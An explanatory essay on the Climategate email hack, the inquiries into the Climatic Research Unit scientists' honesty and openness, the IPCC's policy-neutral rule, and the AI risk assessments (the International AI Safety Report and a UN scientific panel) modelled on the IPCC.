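# The Climategate inquiries, the IPCC's rule against prescribing policy, and AI risk assessments built on the IPCC model

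## The leaked emails, the IPCC and the AI reports modelled on it

Critics and newspapers gave the name Climategate to a controversy that began in November 2009, when an unknown person published about a thousand emails from the Climatic Research Unit (CRU), a small group of climate scientists at the University of East Anglia (UEA) in Norwich, England. Some of these scientists had helped write the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which gives governments a common account of climate science. Critics read the emails as proof that the scientists had manipulated data and shut out opponents. Over the following year, several inquiries examined the scientists' conduct and published work, and a separate review examined the IPCC's procedures. The International AI Safety Report and a United Nations scientific panel, both newer than the IPCC and partly modelled on it, now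 assess artificial intelligence (AI). Both have adopted the IPCC's rule that a report should inform policy without prescribing it.

### What an assessment is

An assessment is a review in which experts judge and synthesise existing research for decision-makers. In primary research, a team produces new results, for example by measuring temperatures or running a model, and publishes them in a paper. Experts writing an assessment read thousands of such papers, decide how far to trust them, and state what the research as a whole supports and how sure they are of it. *Origin and Design*, Skodvin's history of the IPCC's founding, traces the practice back to the nineteenth century, when vaccination was one of its main subjects. Under the definition Skodvin cites, the experts also offer findings relevant to solving a problem. This makes an assessment more contentious than an ordinary literature review,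 because such findings usually affect somebody's interests.

An assessment can also be wrong even when the research behind it is sound, because its authors can misread a paper or rely on a bad source. In 2009 and 2010, critics accused the CRU scientists of misconduct both as researchers, in handling their own data, and as IPCC authors, in deciding what to report from other people's research.

### The IPCC in outline

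The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) founded the IPCC in 1988. It has 195 member governments, though only about half regularly send representatives to its meetings. The governments make the major decisions by consensus and elect the Bureau, the scientific leaders who guide the work. Hundreds of scientists volunteer their time to write the reports. According to an IPCC fact sheet (2024), these authors assess published literature and do no research for the IPCC; thousands of other experts comment on their drafts, and Review Editors check that the authors have dealt with the comments.

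The authors work in three groups. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II the impacts of climate change and how societies can adapt, and Working Group III the ways of limiting it. Each group produces a large report every five to seven years, and a shorter Synthesis Report then combines their findings. Every report has a Summary for Policymakers of around thirty pages, and governments approve its wording line by line in a meeting with the authors. The IPCC has completed six of these assessment cycles and began the seventh in July 2023.

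Making governments the members of the IPCC was new and risky. Earlier large assessments had not involved them so closely, and many people believed, as many still do, that science and politics should stay apart. Skodvin explains the choice partly by distrust. In 1986 the WMO, UNEP and the International Council of Scientific Unions had set up an advisory group on greenhouse gases with two experts from each organisation, and a close observer compared its six members to private consultants working for the heads of the three bodies. Bert Bolin, the Swedish meteorologist who became the IPCC's first chair, told a colleague that many countries, especially developing ones, did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had taken no part. The US Department of Energy had rejected the report of an important 1985 conference at Villach, in Austria, because it was not the work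 of government officials. American agencies disagreed about how urgent the problem was, and compromised by recommending an intergovernmental body. Skodvin also thinks the United States probably wanted more control over any discussion of what governments should do about the climate, at a time when no political forum for that discussion existed.

Jean Ripert, who chaired the negotiations for the UN climate treaty, credited the IPCC's design with educating government officials and making them more ready to negotiate. But the design also exposed the IPCC to political influence, or at least to accusations of it. The IPCC responded with increasingly detailed rules of procedure, which made each assessment slower and more complicated.

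Membership does not guarantee support either. When the US government announced in January 2026 that it was withdrawing, the IPCC replied that participation was voluntary and remained open to every UN and WMO member, with or without a formal announcement. E&E News's *The IPCC said humans cause climate change* reported that the administration had already kept its delegation away from a planning meeting in China, stopped its funding and nominated no authors. In early December 2026 the other governments agreed a budget for 2027 but again put off deciding when the next three reports should appear, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

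Three terms recur in arguments over what such a body may write:

- **Policy-relevant** means bearing on a decision that a government faces, for example by describing the likely effects of its options.
- **Policy-neutral** means not favouring one policy over another, though people dispute what this demands in practice.
- **Policy-prescriptive** means saying what a government ought to do.

The IPCC has described its work as "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive", a phrase that opens the chapter *Policy Relevance and Neutrality*. By this standard, a report can estimate how much a carbon tax would cut emissions but not recommend adopting the tax. Some critics discussed in the chapter think the aim is unattainable because they believe an IPCC report will always prescribe something, if only tacitly.

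### CRU and its temperature record

UEA set up CRU in 1972, before most universities took any interest in recent changes in the climate, and the unit stayed very small. A witness told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that CRU had three full-time academics and about thirty people in total, including research scientists and students (*The disclosure of climate data from the Climatic Research Unit*, 2010). Russell, Boulton and colleagues counted only about sixteen people in all (*The Independent Climate Change E-mails Review*, 2010).

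The unit's importance came from its data. Starting in 1978, CRU's scientists gathered thermometer readings from land stations around the world, divided the land surface into a grid, and calculated how much warmer or cooler each year since 1850 had been than the 1961 to 1990 average. The result is one of the main records showing that the world has warmed. CRU's other main line of work was using tree rings to estimate temperatures over the past thousand years, most of which predate the thermometer. The IPCC's reports cited both prominently, and CRU staff helped write them. Phil Jones, CRU's director, was a coordinating lead author of the 2007 report, and his colleague Keith Briffa was a lead author.

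Russell and colleagues noted that other organisations were compiling temperature records similar to CRU's, including the Goddard Institute for Space Studies and the National Climatic Data Center in the United States. The BBC reported that Berkeley Earth, a later and separate project, had broadly corroborated CRU's results. The BBC's *'ClimateGate'* therefore gave CRU too much weight when it described the temperature record as a foundation of climate science and said that if CRU had falsified it, "the edifice tumbles down". Still, in November 2009 few members of the public knew that other records existed, and an accusation against CRU could easily pass for an accusation against the whole field.

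### From the first post to the last inquiry

On the evening of 17 November 2009, an anonymous message appeared on The Air Vent, a blog sceptical of mainstream climate science. Its author wrote that climate science was "too important to be kept under wraps" and offered what they described as a random selection of correspondence, code and documents. Russell and colleagues later counted 1,073 main emails by 166 authors, dated from March 1996 to 12 November 2009. Together, the emails and other documents made up less than 0.3% of the files on CRU's backup server.

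Most of the emails dealt with routine matters such as data analysis and conferences. The controversy arose from a small number, mostly ones that Jones had written or received. Critics used them to accuse the scientists of adjusting or deleting inconvenient data, abusing peer review to keep opposing papers out of journals, and evading requests under the Freedom of Information Act, the British law that entitles people to ask public bodies for documents.

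| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 November 2009 | The anonymous message appears on The Air Vent |
| 20 November 2009 | News organisations report the story around the world; UEA confirms that someone has taken its data and calls in the police |
| 1 December 2009 | Jones steps aside as director of CRU |
| 3 December 2009 | UEA announces an independent review under Sir Muir Russell, a former senior civil servant (the Russell Review) |
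| 7–18 December 2009 | Governments meet at the UN climate summit in Copenhagen and fail to agree a binding treaty |
| January 2010 | The IPCC admits that its 2007 report gave an unfounded date for the disappearance of the Himalayan glaciers |
| 31 March 2010 | The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee (the Commons committee) publishes its report |
| 14 April 2010 | A panel under Lord Oxburgh, a geologist, reports on CRU's published science (the Oxburgh panel) |
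| July 2010 | The Russell Review reports on the scientists' conduct |
| August 2010 | The InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, reports on the IPCC's procedures (the IAC review) |
| January 2011 | The Commons committee publishes a second report, on how the UEA inquiries had gone |
| November 2011 | A second batch of emails appears, shortly before the UN climate conference in Durban |
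| 18 July 2012 | Norfolk police close their investigation |

The British inquiries cleared the scientists of dishonesty but criticised CRU and UEA for a lack of openness. The chair of the IPCC and the UN Secretary-General jointly requested the IAC review. Its panel, led by the economist Harold Shapiro, examined how the IPCC works and did not investigate CRU.

It is hard to tell whether the emails affected the Copenhagen summit. The BBC thought it at least plausible that they mattered less than the political paralysis in Washington and the growing strength of the emerging economies. It is more likely that they damaged trust. Russell and colleagues, who had no reason to favour CRU's critics, wrote that the release had reduced confidence in climate science worldwide and in the IPCC's findings in particular.

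### What the police concluded

For more than two years nobody could say with authority how the emails had got out. UEA called the material stolen, while some people suspected a whistleblower inside the university. Several people who made submissions to the Russell Review objected to the word "hacked" in its terms of reference, and the reviewers left it to the police to determine what had happened.

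Norfolk Constabulary answered it in July 2012, in a statement that DeSmog reprinted in *UK Police Cease Botched Investigation into Stolen UEA Climate Scientists' Emails* (2012). The detectives had concluded that the release followed a "sophisticated and carefully orchestrated attack" on CRU's files over the internet, and had found no evidence that anyone at or associated with UEA took part. The lead detective, Julian Gregory, described the attack to the news service Climatewire, in an article that Scientific American reprinted as *U.K. Police Close Climategate Inquiry*. He said that the intruders had broken into a backup server between September and November 2009 through a chain of proxy servers, which hide where a connection comes from. At a press briefing that the BBC attended, Gregory added that they had laid false trails. He also thought that they had picked the emails to undermine the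 scientists and timed both releases to influence the climate summits. He inferred this motive from what they published and when, because the police never identified a suspect. The police closed the case when the three-year limit for prosecuting computer misuse was about to run out.

"Hacked" is therefore the right word for how the emails left the university. "Leaked" is accurate only in the loose sense that private material became public without permission, because the evidence is against an insider having released it. However, Gregory told reporters that he could not categorically rule out someone from UEA, since no culprit had been identified.

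### The two AI assessments

The International AI Safety Report (the AI Safety Report) grew out of a summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where thirty countries agreed to support a shared scientific account of the risks of advanced AI. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead it. An interim version came out in May 2024, and the first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February 2026. It covers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of what AI can do, and omits subjects such as privacy and copyright that the first edition had covered. It makes no specific policy recommendations. More than thirty governments and international organisations nominate experts to comment on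 the drafts, but the writers decide the final text. In Skodvin's terms, the AI Safety Report is international because its contributors come from many countries, but it is not intergovernmental because states are not its members.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel) has a formal mandate from governments. The UN General Assembly created it on 26 August 2025 in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which limits it to non-military AI and requires a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report every year. Its forty members serve in a personal capacity for three years. More than 2,600 people applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, and in March they elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate,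 as co-chairs. Bengio now has a leading role in both AI assessments. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI governance. The United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

Both papers describe what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence before they act on AI, but by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late for action to do much good. This pushes assessors to report early, on thin evidence, and to stay close to the decisions governments are about to make, which is when an opponent can most easily find a mistake or a sentence that looks like advocacy. The CRU scientists learned how much opponents could make of a few private emails. How should people run an assessment so that governments can use it and those who dislike its findings will still believe it?

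## Investigating the emails

In late 2009, UEA faced suspicions that CRU's results were wrong and that its scientists had behaved badly. It asked Lord Oxburgh's panel to examine the science and Sir Muir Russell's team to examine the scientists' conduct. Members of Parliament opened their own inquiry. In the United States, Pennsylvania State University (Penn State) investigated Michael Mann, a climate scientist on its staff who had written more of the released emails than anyone except Phil Jones.

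### Who investigated, and how

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee had to work quickly because Parliament was about to dissolve for an election. It announced its inquiry on 22 January 2010, received 58 written submissions and heard all its witnesses on one day, 1 March. The witnesses included Jones, UEA's vice-chancellor, a former Information Commissioner (the official who enforces the Freedom of Information Act), three government chief scientists, and Lord Lawson and Benny Peiser of the Global Warming Policy Foundation, a group critical of mainstream climate science. The members wrote that with more time they would have preferred a wider inquiry into the science of global warming. One member, the Labour MP Graham Stringer, voted alone against several of the main findings.

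The Oxburgh panel was even quicker, reporting just over three weeks after UEA announced it. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, recommended Oxburgh as chair and advised on the six other scientists, including a statistician and two atmospheric scientists. UEA also consulted the Royal Society before suggesting which of CRU's papers the panel should concentrate on.

Russell had more time and freedom, since UEA let him choose his team and write his own terms of reference. Russell and colleagues began by publishing a list of the allegations as they understood them, so that critics could object if the team had misunderstood. They received about a hundred submissions, none of which suggested a misunderstanding. The team then interviewed CRU and UEA staff in private and published notes of the conversations, although the Commons committee had asked for public interviews wherever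 possible. They did not interview CRU's critics, reasoning that natural justice required a hearing only for people about whom they would make findings. The only outsiders they interviewed about the substance were two IPCC Review Editors.

Penn State investigated Mann in two stages, according to *Summarizing the Investigations on Climate Science* by the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation. In February 2010, a first committee found no substance in the charges that he had falsified or suppressed data, deleted emails, or misused confidential information. In June, a second committee unanimously rejected the remaining charge, that he had seriously departed from accepted research practice, partly because it reasoned that success like his depends on high standards. That is weak evidence, since a successful researcher can still cut corners. The second committee did criticise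 him for passing on other people's unpublished manuscripts without their consent.

Three federal bodies in the United States also went through the emails, each for its own purposes.

| Inquiry | Reported | What it examined | Method | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons committee | March 2010 | Integrity of the research; remit of the Russell Review; independence of other temperature records | 58 submissions, one day of hearings | No case to answer on dishonesty; a culture of withholding information |
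| Oxburgh panel | April 2010 | Integrity of CRU's published research | Seven scientists read papers and interviewed the authors | No deliberate malpractice; CRU should work more closely with statisticians |
| Penn State | February and June 2010 | Four allegations against Mann | Emails, documents and interviews, in two stages | No substance in any of the four; carelessness with manuscripts |
| Russell Review | July 2010 | Honesty, rigour and openness of CRU's scientists | About 100 submissions, interviews, its own temperature analysis | Honesty and rigour not in doubt; a consistent lack of openness |
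| Environmental Protection Agency | July 2010 | Whether the emails undermined its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public | Review of petitions that cited the emails | Petitions rejected |
| Commerce Department inspector general | February 2011 | Conduct of scientists at the department's climate and weather agency | Review of the emails, interviews | No evidence of improper manipulation of data |
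| National Science Foundation inspector general | August 2011 | Whether Mann, whose work the foundation had funded, committed misconduct | Penn State's records, further interviews | No evidence of research misconduct |

### Reading private emails as evidence

The emails ran to 3,375 pages when printed. Jones had written 174 of the main ones, Mann 140 and Keith Briffa, who led CRU's tree-ring work, 117. The emails were informal and often rude. CRU's scientists used words such as "prat" and "crap" to describe their critics or their critics' work, and Jones admitted to the Commons committee that he had written some "awful" emails.

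Russell and colleagues decided to use the emails as leads and to look elsewhere for proof. They argued that people write more loosely in email than in other media, and that the same phrase could support opposite readings. They also presumed that whoever released the emails had picked them to make a case. The team tried to examine the rest of CRU's backup server to see how typical the released emails were, but the size of the archive and the continuing police investigation largely prevented this, so nobody established what the unreleased emails contained.

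Even from this sample, the team thought they could see a pattern of the leading scientists uniting against critics who often attacked their integrity as well as their work. This may have kept some of the scientists from seeing that certain criticisms had merit.

### The temperature record

Critics of CRU's land temperature record alleged that CRU had blocked access to the raw readings, adjusted them without good reason (perhaps to manufacture recent warming), and withheld the details others needed to check its work.

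To build the record, CRU's scientists compare each station's monthly readings with that station's 1961 to 1990 average, then average the differences within boxes of five degrees latitude by five degrees longitude. Some readings need correcting first, because moving a station uphill, for example, would lower its temperatures even if the climate hadn't changed. The 2006 version of the record used 4,138 stations, of which CRU had adjusted 298.

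Russell and colleagues tested the first two complaints by trying to build a temperature record without CRU's help. They downloaded readings from two public collections in the United States, the Global Historical Climatology Network and the archive of the National Center for Atmospheric Research. As a spot check, they also got Japanese readings directly from Japan's weather service. They kept every station with enough data to calculate a normal temperature and made no other selection or adjustment. Writing the program took less than two days. They produced three curves, using the Network's unadjusted readings, its adjusted readings and the National Center's unadjusted readings. All three closely matched each other and CRU's curve. According to the University of East Anglia, the team released example code in October 2010 so that others could repeat the exercise.

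CRU could hardly have withheld readings that anyone could download. Its adjustments could not have created the warming either, because the curve looked much the same without them. To rig the result, CRU would have had to corrupt the public archives as well, or conspire with several independent groups that had found the same trend.

The exercise could not show that the curves were correct. The two archives overlap heavily, so a fault in the readings themselves, such as extra warmth from cities growing around the thermometers, would appear in every curve. Russell and colleagues acknowledged that they had not examined such faults, or the sharp fall in the number of stations after 1991. The Commons committee offered better evidence for the curves, noting that two groups using satellite observations, and therefore entirely different data, had also confirmed CRU's findings.

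The third complaint was largely justified. CRU had listed all 3,276 stations behind the first version of its record, in 1986, but not the thousand or so it added later. Researchers had been asking for the missing names since 2002. When one of them made a formal request in January 2007, UEA refused, saying the raw readings were already public. The requester replied that the readings were useless without a list of the stations CRU had used and the source of each one's data. UEA supplied the list that October. Even with the list, the Russell team could match only 90% of the stations to the Global Historical Climatology Network, because archives name and number their stations differently. The team called CRU "unhelpful and defensive" and recommended that it publish enough information with each paper for others to replicate the results.

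Jones had refused one researcher, Warwick Hughes, by asking why he should hand over data "when your aim is to try and find something wrong with it". But scientists check each other's work by trying to find something wrong with it. Jones and UEA's vice-chancellor gave the Commons committee better reasons: agreements with some national weather services forbade CRU to pass on their data, and climate scientists did not normally publish their raw data and code. The committee accepted that Jones had followed common practice but thought the practice should change. NASA had shown this was possible by putting all its data and programs online.

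An older dispute concerned weather stations in China. In 1990 Jones and others published a paper on how much the growth of cities affects temperature records. It used Chinese data from Wei-Chyung Wang, of the State University of New York at Albany, who had stated that few if any of the chosen stations had moved. In 2007 a critic, Douglas Keenan, accused Wang of fabricating this claim. Wang's university investigated and cleared him of fabrication. Jones later conceded to the journal *Nature* that some stations probably had moved and that losing the records of their positions was not acceptable. But in 2008 he had published a new analysis in which the exact locations made no important difference, and the Russell team considered this an adequate response.

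### Tree rings and "hide the decline"

To estimate temperatures from before thermometer records began, researchers drill cores from trees and measure the width and density of each annual ring. They compare rings with thermometer readings from the same years to work out how width and density relate to temperature, then apply that relationship to older rings. The method works only if trees responded to temperature in the same way throughout.

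In some places, tree rings stopped tracking temperature. Jones told the Commons committee that one set of trees had followed temperature well from the late nineteenth century until 1960, but then "did not go up as much as the real temperatures had". Scientists call this divergence, and in 2010 they did not fully understand its cause. The "decline" in the most famous email was therefore a decline in the temperatures implied by the tree rings. Thermometers showed warming over the same years.

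Divergence is still a serious problem for estimates of past temperatures. If trees failed to register warmth after 1960, they might also have failed to register it in the Middle Ages, when there were no thermometers to check them against. Lord Lawson told the committee that when tree rings depart from measured temperatures, a normal person concludes that they may not be very reliable.

In November 1999 Jones was preparing a graph of the past thousand years for the cover of the World Meteorological Organization's annual statement on the climate. He told colleagues that he had used "Mike's Nature trick of adding in the real temps" to each series from 1981 onwards, and to Keith's from 1961, "to hide the decline". Mike was Mann, who had published a temperature reconstruction in *Nature* the year before, and Keith was Briffa. Jones had joined thermometer readings to the end of every reconstruction,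 after cutting off Briffa's at 1960, when the tree rings began to diverge from measured temperatures. The caption listed both natural records and instruments as sources, but did not indicate where one gave way to the other or that part of Briffa's series had been left out.

The word "trick" turned out to matter little. Jones explained that he meant a good way of dealing with a problem. Even Lord Lawson accepted this, but he called hiding the data "reprehensible." Stephen McIntyre, a Canadian critic who ran the blog Climate Audit, likewise told the Russell team that the trick was simply to delete inconvenient data.

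The Commons committee rejected this charge because CRU's scientists had discussed divergence openly, including in a 1998 paper in *Nature*. It took "hide the decline" as shorthand for discarding data known to be wrong. Stringer wanted to say instead that the committee had not heard enough evidence to decide, but he lost the vote three to one. The published papers are good evidence that CRU was not concealing divergence from other specialists, but they don't help someone who sees the cover of the WMO statement and has never read a paper about tree rings.

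Russell and colleagues dealt with this better. They found nothing wrong in principle with cutting a series short or joining two kinds of data. But they said Jones should have made both steps plain, ideally in the graph and at least in the caption or text, and they called the figure "misleading" because he had not. They gave weight to the later appearance of a similar graph in the IPCC's 2001 report, which became a symbol of global warming. Jones's original graph was the cover picture of a short annual report that hardly discussed it.

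This finding is compatible with their view that the scientists were honest, because a graph can mislead readers even if its author had no intention to deceive them. CRU's papers discussed divergence openly, which counts against such an intention, though the email shows that Jones knew the graph would look tidier than the data behind it.

The review also considered whether CRU had chosen its trees to get the answer it wanted. Much of the argument was about a series from the Yamal peninsula in Siberia, which included few trees for the most recent years. Critics showed that other trees from the same region gave different results. Russell and colleagues replied that this proved little unless a critic could also show that the alternative trees were more representative over the whole period, that using them would materially change a reconstruction, and that substituting them everywhere would change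 the overall conclusion about recent warmth. To show misconduct, the critic would also need evidence that the scientists knew all this. Nobody had made that case, and only four of the twelve reconstructions in the IPCC's 2007 report definitely used the Yamal series.

CRU did not own the Yamal measurements and had correctly referred the one person who asked for them to the Russian researchers who owned them. But the data did not go into a public archive until 2009, nine years after Briffa first published work based on them. The team thought CRU should have made sure they were archived sooner.

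Briffa had also written of "bodging" a tree-ring series from Torneträsk in Sweden. In a 1992 paper, he had raised the post-1750 values derived from ring density so that they agreed with those from ring width. He had described the adjustment fully in the paper, and later work supported it.

### Peer review

Critics alleged that CRU's scientists had pressed journals to reject papers they disliked. Russell and colleagues examined three cases after asking Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*, what behaviour an editor would consider normal. Horton replied that exchanges over contested papers are often aggressive and personal, and that outsiders sometimes write to warn an editor about a paper. He said such behaviour becomes unacceptable when someone suppresses ideas that would otherwise pass review.

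In 2003 the journal *Climate Research* published a paper by Willie Soon and Sallie Baliunas, who argued from 240 earlier studies that recent temperatures were not unusual for the past thousand years. Jones wrote to Mann that he would tell the journal he was having nothing more to do with it until it got rid of "this troublesome editor", Chris de Freitas. None of the four reviewers had recommended rejection. But many climate scientists thought the paper badly flawed, partly because it mixed evidence about temperature with evidence about rainfall, and the publisher later admitted that the journal should have asked for revisions. Several editors resigned in protest at the paper's publication. The Russell team judged the reaction to the paper understandable and found no undue pressure. That conclusion depends heavily on the paper being flawed, but the team declined to judge whether it was. Threatening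 to boycott a journal until it drops an editor would look much worse if the paper had been sound.

The second case involved Sonja Boehmer-Christiansen, editor of *Energy & Environment*, a journal that published several of CRU's critics. She complained that Jones had put pressure on her university. She had emailed a government-backed climate service and others, warning of possible "scientific fraud" by CRU, and Jones had complained to her head of department. The head of department replied sympathetically but said he would want to protect an academic's freedom to be critical, and Jones let the matter drop. The team found no attempt to influence her journal and called Jones's response measured.

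The last case shows how much an email's meaning can depend on the emails around it. Briffa edited the journal *The Holocene*, and in June 2003 he asked a reviewer for "a hard and if required an extensive case for rejecting" a paper. On its own, this reads like an editor ordering a negative review. Briffa gave the team the rest of the correspondence, which showed that another reviewer had recommended rejection ten months earlier and that he had been waiting a year for the second report. When it came, it was lukewarm, and he offered the authors a fast route to publication if they could answer the criticisms. He was pressing for a particular verdict, which editors should not do, but he did not use the review to reject the paper.

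### The two IPCC chapters

For anyone running an assessment, the most serious charge was that Jones and Briffa had used their positions as IPCC authors to keep opposing research out of the 2007 report.

Jones and Kevin Trenberth were the two coordinating lead authors of the chapter on observed temperatures. In 2004 Ross McKitrick, an economist, and Patrick Michaels published a paper arguing that much of the measured warming on land came from economic development around the weather stations. If they were right, the land had been warming by 0.11°C a decade, or even 0.06°C, instead of 0.27°C. Jones told Mann that he and Trenberth would keep this paper and another out of the report somehow, "even if we have to redefine what the peer-review literature is".

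Neither the first draft nor the second mentioned the paper. When a reviewer, Vincent Gray, objected, the authors replied that there were plenty of references and that they had cited "those of value". The final text cited the paper but rejected it. The authors wrote that the places with the most economic development were also those that changes in atmospheric circulation had warmed most, so the link between development and warming "ceases to be statistically significant". McKitrick called this an invented result, because nobody had published a statistical test to support it.

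Jones told Russell and colleagues that he had written the email on the spur of the moment and forgotten it. He said the paper was plainly flawed, because such a small trend on land would clash with the ocean and satellite records, and that a significance test made no sense without first allowing for atmospheric circulation. He added that the authors had decided together what to include, with someone else leading the section in question. The Review Editor, Sir Brian Hoskins, supported him on the last point. He said that the whole team made such decisions, that Jones was one voice among many, and that the chapter's rigour had impressed him.

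The team concluded that Jones had not been biased and had not improperly excluded anything. They were less sure that the authors had been right to leave the paper out of the drafts. The argument was still going on in peer-reviewed journals in 2010, and the team thought the authors might have rejected the paper too easily, but said this was speculation without better evidence. On the disputed sentence, they found that scientists who disagreed with McKitrick had given the same physical explanation consistently for six years, so the authors had not invented it. This answers the charge of making up an argument, but the sentence still lacked the test that "statistically significant" normally implies.

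Briffa was a lead author of the chapter on past climates, which had to address the "hockey stick", the graph by Mann and two colleagues in which Northern Hemisphere temperatures stay fairly level for centuries and then rise sharply in the twentieth. In 2003 McIntyre and McKitrick reported that they could not reproduce the graph and that its shape came largely from errors and the choice of trees. The chapter responded mainly by citing a paper by Eugene Wahl and Caspar Ammann, who had reproduced it.

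That paper was late, because the journal had accepted it only provisionally by the deadline for references, 16 December 2005, and did not fully accept it until the end of February 2006. The reviewer for the US government pointed out that the paper had changed substantially in between and asked the IPCC authors to delete everything that relied on it. They refused, saying that the rules then in force allowed the citation. In July 2006 Briffa sent the confidential comments on the draft to Wahl, who was not an official reviewer, and asked for his help. Briffa worried that he was "not as objective as perhaps I should be".

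Briffa defended himself partly on substance, saying that McIntyre and McKitrick had dropped 77 of the 95 tree-ring series for the years before 1500 when they tried to repeat the original method. The chapter also acknowledged that one of their statistical criticisms might have some basis, but put its effect at about 0.05°C. The hockey stick was only one of twelve reconstructions in the chapter's main graph. IPCC rules did not forbid authors to seek outside advice, as Briffa had from Wahl, and the chapter's two coordinating authors knew that he had done so.

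John Mitchell, a Review Editor for the chapter, thought it reasonable to use new work on so important a question, since a report limited to published papers would be two years out of date when it appeared. But he found Briffa's email to Wahl "problematic". It looked to him like an honest request for a check on fairness, yet Briffa had stressed confidentiality three times, as if he knew he might be acting improperly. Russell and colleagues agreed that Briffa seemed aware of this, but they cleared him of misconduct because the rest of the correspondence showed him trying to be fair to the critics. In another email, Briffa had urged a colleague not to "over egg the pudding" by claiming more than the evidence supported.

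In both cases the team relied on the fact that large groups had written the chapters, so neither man could settle the wording alone. That is a good reason to trust the chapters but a weaker defence of Jones, who had said he meant to keep a paper out. If he failed because reviewers objected and his co-authors agreed to include it, that reflects well on the procedure rather than on him.

### Freedom of information

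The inquiries found real failings here. The Freedom of Information Act and parallel rules for environmental information came fully into force on 1 January 2005. Both required public bodies, including universities, to answer requests within 20 working days, to help people make them, and to release the information they held unless a specific exemption applied. This included data that had originally come from someone else. CRU could refer people to another source only if they could reasonably get the information there.

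Within weeks of the Freedom of Information Act taking effect, Jones was thinking about how to avoid it. In February 2005 he told Mann that if two of CRU's critics ever heard of the Act, "I think I'll delete the file rather than send to anyone". Later that month he asked other colleagues not to tell anyone that Britain had the law. Until 2007 CRU answered requests informally, without passing them to the university's information officer.

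UEA logged seven requests about CRU between the start of 2007 and the middle of 2009 (four in 2007, two in 2008 and one in the first half of 2009) and refused three of them. Then about sixty arrived in five days at the end of July 2009, most of them asking about confidentiality agreements with other countries. They were plainly part of a campaign, as one sender had forgotten to replace the words "insert 5 or so countries" in a template. UEA told the Commons committee that the requests had overwhelmed it. Richard Thomas, the former Information Commissioner, did not think 61 was a huge number, and Lord Lawson pointed out that the evasion had come before the July requests. Russell and colleagues agreed with Lawson about the order and found that CRU had helped to bring the campaign about by being unhelpful earlier. They also recognised that such a campaign could overwhelm a small research unit,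 and asked the Information Commissioner for guidance on handling one.

The most serious evidence concerned the deletion of emails. David Holland, a critic of the IPCC, had asked for the emails that Briffa and his CRU colleague Tim Osborn had exchanged about their chapter of the 2007 report (AR4). On 9 May 2008 Jones forwarded the request to Mann and others and wrote that "we think we've found a way around this". On 29 May he asked Mann, "Can you delete any emails you may have had with Keith re AR4?" and added that Briffa would do the same. That December he told another colleague that he had deleted "loads of emails" two months earlier. A week later he told the same colleague that the information officer had warned him not to.

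Russell and colleagues called Jones's message a "clear incitement" to delete emails, but wrote that they had seen no evidence of any attempt to delete information that someone had already requested. This is hard to reconcile with the dates in Holland's evidence to the Commons committee, which put his request before Jones's message. The team may have meant that they had no proof that anyone did as Jones asked. But if those dates are right, Jones was asking colleagues to destroy the kind of material that Holland had requested, which looks like an attempt whether or not it succeeded. Many of the deleted emails probably survived on the backup server, the source of the emails that became public.

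Section 77 of the Act makes it a crime to destroy or conceal information to prevent its release once someone entitled to it has asked for it. Prosecutors had only six months from the offence to bring a case. In January 2010 the Deputy Information Commissioner said publicly that UEA had mishandled Holland's requests and that the time for considering a prosecution had long passed. UEA protested that nobody had investigated and that it had first heard of the finding from a journalist. The Commons committee saw some merit in both positions. It found prima facie evidence of a breach, meaning enough on the face of it to need an answer, and wanted either Russell or the Information Commissioner to settle the matter. It also asked ministers to review the time limit, because concealment seldom comes to light within six months.

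No court or regulator ever decided whether anyone at CRU had committed the crime of deliberately destroying information. The UK Government's *Government Response to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee* (2010) confirmed that the Commissioner would not open a criminal investigation because of the time limit. In July 2010 the Commissioner did find that UEA had committed a much less serious breach, missing the deadlines that two environmental information rules set for supplying information and for refusing it.

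Both British inquiries also blamed the university. The Commons committee placed much of the responsibility on UEA, which it thought had found ways to support CRU's resistance. Russell and colleagues found that the information officer lacked the standing to challenge senior professors. Jones had boasted in an email that a couple of half-hour sessions had persuaded UEA's staff that they need not comply with requests from the kind of people making them. The officer denied behaving that way. Overall, the team found that both the scientists and the university had shown "a consistent pattern of failing to display the proper degree of openness".

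### Right, honest and open

WRI wrote that the first four reviews had exonerated the scientists and left their main findings intact. How far this is true depends on three separate questions: whether the science was right, whether the scientists were honest, and whether they were open.

The inquiries revealed least about whether the science was right. Russell and colleagues showed that CRU's processing had not created the warming trend, but otherwise offered no opinion on the science. The Commons committee left the matter to Oxburgh, whose panel looked for malpractice in selected papers and did not redo the work. The best reason to believe CRU's temperature record is that other groups got the same answer, before and after the affair. The tree-ring estimates are less certain, as CRU's own scientists had written.

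The inquiries agreed about the scientists' honesty, but their evidence was stronger on some charges than on others. It was strongest where they could check a charge against records such as the public temperature archives or the full correspondence about Briffa's reviewer, rather than rely on the scientists' word. They depended largely on Jones's own explanation of what he had intended when he wrote about hiding a decline or keeping papers out, so their evidence was weakest on those questions.

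None of the inquiries cleared CRU on openness, and its lack of openness made the other accusations easier to believe. Russell and colleagues thought that modest early action on the requests would probably have prevented much of the later trouble. For years, the main thing CRU's critics could not get from any public archive was a list of weather stations like those CRU had readily published in the 1980s.

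## Judging whether an inquiry settles the matter

An inquiry can settle only the questions its members examined, and readers will accept the answers only if they trust how the members reached them. Its scope and credibility depend largely on who commissions it, who sits on it, how the members choose their evidence, whether they hear witnesses in public, and whether they judge people's conduct or the science itself.

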